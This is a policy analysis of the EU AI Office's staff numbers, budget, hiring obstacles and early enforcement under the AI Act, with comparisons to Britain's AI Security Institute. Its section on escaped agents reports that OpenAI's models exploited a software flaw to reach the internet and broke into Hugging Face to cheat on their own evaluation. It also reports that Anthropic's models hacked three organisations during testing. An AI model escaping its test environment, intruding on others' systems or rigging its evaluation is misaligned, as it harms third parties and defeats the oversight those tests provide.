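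Companies could object that the omnibus was meant to reduce their costs. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the Parliament, Niestadt (2026) reports that the Commission estimates administrative savings of up to €429.5 million a year. A fee that raised €8.2 million would take back about 2% of that, so the objection is more political than economic. A more serious concern is that the office could come to depend on a handful of companies for its income. The Digital Services Act reduces this risk by making the fee compulsory and linking the total to the Commission's costs, so a company cannot threaten to withdraw its money.

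Dividing the bill would be harder for models than for platforms. A company may offer a model through its own chatbot, sell access to other businesses or release the weights for anyone to download, and in the last case it may not know how many people use it. Revenue or the computing power used in training might be a better measure than user numbers, although neither exactly matches the work a model creates for the office. If fees were also capped based on net income, as they are for platforms, a developer running at a loss could pay nothing even if its models needed the most scrutiny.

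The legal form of fee rules also matters. In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set the 2023 platform fees for Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had put its method for counting users in those individual decisions when the law required a general act. The court kept the fees in effect for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the error.

A fee on model providers would need new legislation. The European Commission plans to review the omnibus changes along with the rest of the AI Act in August 2029. If legislators waited for that review, the office would need another source of money for its contract staff in 2028 and 2029.

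## How to judge whether the office has enough staff and money

Staff numbers are a better guide to the AI Office's capacity than the budget, which mixes its costs with those of other work. But the numbers come from scattered statements that count different things. Kroet reported the Commission's first staffing plan in early 2024, and *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (Law Society of Ireland, 2024) covered a larger figure that the Commission announced that May. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP) who worked on the AI Act, gave his own count in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024). The 2025 figure comes from *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published by Transformer, a news site on AI policy. For 2026, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reported Commissioner Virkkunen's reply to an MEP, and *EU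 Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) gave a figure for the two units that do most of the regulatory work.

| Date | Whole office | Staff on the AI Act | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | about 100 planned (80 recruited, 20 transferred) | no figure | Kroet |
| May 2024 | more than 140 announced | no figure | Law Society of Ireland |
| December 2024 | about 85 | about 30 | Voss |
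| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | no figure | Transformer |
| June 2026 | more than 140 | over 40 in the AI Safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| End of July 2026 | no figure | 71 in the compliance and safety units | Politis |

In May 2024 the Commission said that the office would employ more than 140 people when it started work that June. In autumn 2025 the office planned to hire another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. Recruitment fell behind that plan, and in her June 2026 reply Virkkunen still put the number of staff at "more than 140".

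The European Commission's web page on the office mentions a political agreement from May 2026 but still gives the older figure of 125, so it doesn't help in tracking recent changes.

### One round of recruitment, reported three times

Three reports of new staff almost certainly describe the same posts, the omnibus posts. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, wrote that the office planned to hire 53 people. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported an expansion of 38 people in July 2026, and Politis described about 40 new contract positions. There were 53 omnibus posts in total, of which 38, or "approximately 40", were new, so adding the three figures to get 131 recruits would count many posts more than once.

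The Commission had costed the 38 posts the previous November. McNeil's article for the Associated Press linked them to AI agents breaking out of test environments, but those incidents happened much later, in the month the article appeared. Applications for the contract jobs closed on 8 September, according to *EU AI Office Hiring 40 Enforcement Staff Signals Q4 Crackdown* (Nair, 2026), and Politis reported that the Commission expected the positions to become available during 2027. The office has therefore probably spent its first months of enforcement with little more than the staff it had in the summer.

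### Thirty-six, forty or seventy-one

A few days before the enforcement powers began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, which appears to contradict Virkkunen's "over 40". None of the office's six units has that name, but the description fits AI Safety, the unit for which Virkkunen gave her figure.

The two counts may differ because people left between June and July, or because one of them excludes administrative staff or national experts on loan. Politis' total of 71 leaves 35 people for the compliance unit on Stan's figure and about 30 on Virkkunen's. Both are plausible, so the total does not show which count is right. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40 people in September. "About 40" is the safer figure to quote, and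 a difference of four or five people would not change whether any of the targets proposed by critics has been met.

Treating the 36 as the EU's whole enforcement team is a bigger error. A short Czech article, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), makes this error and leaves out the compliance unit, which works on investigations and sanctions. The best available figure for enforcement staff is 71, about half of the office.

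The other half mostly works on promoting AI and its uses. According to the OECD's policy database, the office also represents the Commission in international bodies such as the G7 and the Council of Europe. Even the 71 do not spend all their time on cases, because their units also write guidelines and help national authorities apply the Act.

Most of the office's growth has nevertheless been in enforcement staff. Voss counted about 30 people working on the Act in December 2024, so that group has since grown by about 41, compared with about 55 for the whole office. His count may not match the present units exactly, but the trend is clear enough.

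### The workload and the Commission's own estimate

Transformer put the office's responsibilities at well over 100 in autumn 2025, before the omnibus added more. From 2 December 2026, the office must also enforce new bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content showing people without their consent.

The office doesn't choose all of its work. The European Commission opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a separate channel for companies that build on other firms' models. If complaints double, the office can rank them, but it still needs staff to read them.

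ChatGPT also creates a coordination problem. The Commission has designated it a very large online search engine, so the Digital Services Act covers the service while the AI Act covers the underlying model. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, recommends that the Commission's two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments. This could prevent duplicated work later, but staff would first have to set it up.

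The office's staffing can be compared with the Commission's own estimates. In early 2024 the Commission estimated that the AI Act would need 100 people from 2025, and the omnibus statement later added 38 new posts, for a total of 138. The compliance and safety units had 71 people in July 2026. If all 40 recruits arrived, the units would have about 111 people, still about a fifth below the Commission's total.

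The comparison is rough because some people in other units may also work on the Act. Voss complained in 2024 that the Commission had promised 80 extra staff for the AI Act but seemed to have spread them across the office, including to work on international coordination and AI for societal good.

### Where the targets of 200 and 160 come from

Voss asked for more than 200 people in the compliance and safety units by the end of 2025. He took the number from Virkkunen's promise to expand the team that enforces the Digital Services Act to 200 by the same date, and argued that the AI Act deserved equal ambition. This is a reasonable political benchmark, but it isn't based on a count of tasks, and overseeing AI models may require quite a different number of staff from overseeing online platforms. In July 2026, seven months after his deadline, the two units had about 36% of the staff he had asked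 for.

The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph cites this figure and the think tank's finding that the office's projected staffing and budget looked inadequate, but doesn't show how the 160 was calculated. The figure is lower than Voss's but covers less work, since it excludes the bans and the AI systems that the omnibus transferred to the office. The AI Safety unit has about a quarter of the recommended 160 people. If everyone in the compliance unit also worked on models, which is unlikely, the office would have 44% of the recommended number.

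In September 2026, eight think tanks and dozens of experts repeated the demand for 160 people by 2030 in an open letter to the Commission, according to AI Founders. Pour Demain gave the same number and target year, so the letter is better evidence that others support its estimate than that they reached it independently.

AI Founders predicts that a small team will act on complaints instead of checking companies systematically, and that this will change once the team reaches 80 people, half of the 160. The first part is plausible, but the threshold looks like a guess. The article also applies it to Czech companies that use AI in healthcare or recruitment. National authorities will supervise most of those systems, so the size of the Brussels team matters much less to these companies.

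### How the Commission has answered

Virkkunen gave her figures in reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP. After revelations about Anthropic's model Mythos, he had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. She answered that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She also pointed to the powers that would become binding in August and to support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos.

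The reply answers the question about expertise better than the question about capacity. A unit of 40 with mostly technical staff is a serious team, larger than the whole group that Voss counted in 2024. But to judge whether it is large enough, readers also need the Commission's estimates of how many models the team must examine and how long an evaluation takes. The reply, as Pisonero Hernández reports it, contains neither.

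The Commission can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met in the summer of 2026. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and verification of AI systems, became the office's lead scientific adviser. Counting the panel's members as office staff would be misleading because they are advisers rather than full-time investigators.

Uuk reports that in the autumn Voss, who belongs to the same German party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, told a Politico podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Voss also said that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology, a problem that more staff would not necessarily solve. At a conference around the same time, Virkkunen said that the EU would keep enforcing its rules and called for closer cooperation among national AI safety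 organisations.

The New York Times article that Uuk summarises, based on more than 20 interviews, concluded that enforcement had been hampered by limits on staff and budget and by fears about competitiveness, which had slowed the Act's implementation. It also reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to step up regulation. More investigators would help little if the Commission's leaders were reluctant to let them open cases.

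### The comparison with Britain

Critics often compare the office with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had more than 150 staff when Voss wrote in December 2024. By August 2025, the latest count in Transformer's report, it had about 250, including about 90 technical staff. That was at least twice as many technical staff as the AI Office's safety unit had a year later.

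The British institute does not enforce a law, so it needs no investigators to build cases that will survive in court and no staff to answer companies' formal objections. The AI Office has to do this legal work as well as evaluate models, with fewer people, which makes the staffing gap look worse for the EU. However, the office can compel companies to provide access that the institute has to negotiate, and it could rely on published British research instead of repeating it. A fair comparison would cover only the two bodies' technical staff and treat the EU's need for lawyers separately.

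The budget comparison is weaker. Transformer, citing the Center for Future Generations, contrasts the institute's initial £100 million with €46.5 million for the AI Office, but it is unclear which years and costs the €46.5 million covers. The British body was certainly better funded at the start, but the claim that it had "over double" the money depends on the uncertain European figure.

### Which problems more money would solve

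Adding 89 contract posts, to go from the 111 people in the two units to Voss's figure of 200, would cost about €9 million a year at the omnibus statement's average of €101,000 per post. That is under 7% of the new money in Digital Europe's AI line for 2026, but almost half of the much smaller line that pays contract staff. The Commission could afford the salaries by funding fewer AI projects, but finding 89 suitable people would be harder.

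Pay is one obstacle to hiring. Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at low rates, in the office's job advertisements, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the Act, said the salaries would be good in almost any other sector. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales, which make it hard for managers to offer more. A larger Digital Europe budget would fund more jobs, but on the same pay scales.

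The office can also hire only EU citizens, and it faces informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at interface, said the pool of European AI talent is very small and many people in it prefer the United States or cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The British institute can pay more than ordinary civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two members of the AI Office moved to the institute in 2025.

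Hiring also takes a long time. Candidates wait for months and some accept other jobs in the meantime, according to Risto Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher, as the site discloses.) In the clearest example, applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced Abate's appointment about 19 months later, at the end of July 2026. The Commission presumably had funding for a single senior post throughout, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain the delay.

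Some good candidates have joined despite these obstacles. The safety unit's early recruits included Jan Brauner from Oxford, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. The office can evidently attract some people who care more about the work than the salary, but it is less clear that it can find another hundred.

The omnibus statement included about €1.9 million for the 38 new posts in the second half of 2026, but the Commission expected the positions in 2027. Slow hiring may have left that money unused. Alternatively, the Commission may have been unable to free the money from a support line already committed to other costs, and waited for the transfer planned for 2027 from the AI line. The published budget does not show which happened.

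The office can partly avoid the limits of the staff rules by spending operational money on outside laboratories, which can pay engineers market rates and, depending on the terms of the tender, employ people who are not EU citizens. But Christoph warns that the pool of independent evaluators who can assess the most advanced models is even smaller than the office's own staff. Officials would also still have to define the tests, judge the results and make the legal decisions. Extra programme funding would directly remove only one staffing obstacle, the shortage of contract posts. Changing the pay scales or the citizenship rule would require changing the EU's staff rules, and faster hiring is an administrative matter.

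### What the escaped agents show

The incidents of summer 2026 are the closest the office has come to a practical test. Stan describes how OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation. On 31 July Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing.

Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) reports that both companies disclosed the break-ins themselves, so the incidents do not show that the office can discover such a problem on its own. It is also unfair to blame the office for its response in July, because it could not yet compel anyone to answer.

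The period after 2 August is more informative. The office sent its first requests to model providers promptly, and Mätzler, a lawyer for the providers, judged that it had "done its homework". That is good evidence that the staff had prepared, since a lawyer for the providers has little reason to flatter them. But according to Yicai, the office did not send its specific requests about the incidents until October, at least eight weeks after its powers began.

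A lack of staff could explain that pace, but so could legal uncertainty. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers were still disputing in October whether the Act covers the incidents, and hiring more engineers would not settle that question. The office's preference for dialogue would also have slowed a formal case, however many staff it had.

Enforcement of the Digital Services Act gives some idea of a normal pace. The Commission opened its first proceedings, against X, within months of the main duties taking effect in August 2023. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph notes that the team on those cases was larger and had experience from competition law. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, the AI Office will have moved about as fast with fewer people.

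The office's technical capacity remains largely untested, because asking questions requires far less of it than evaluating a model. Two formal investigations could require the safety unit to examine both companies' models and internal testing procedures at once, while continuing its routine supervision of other providers. Most of the new contract staff would probably arrive after that work had begun.
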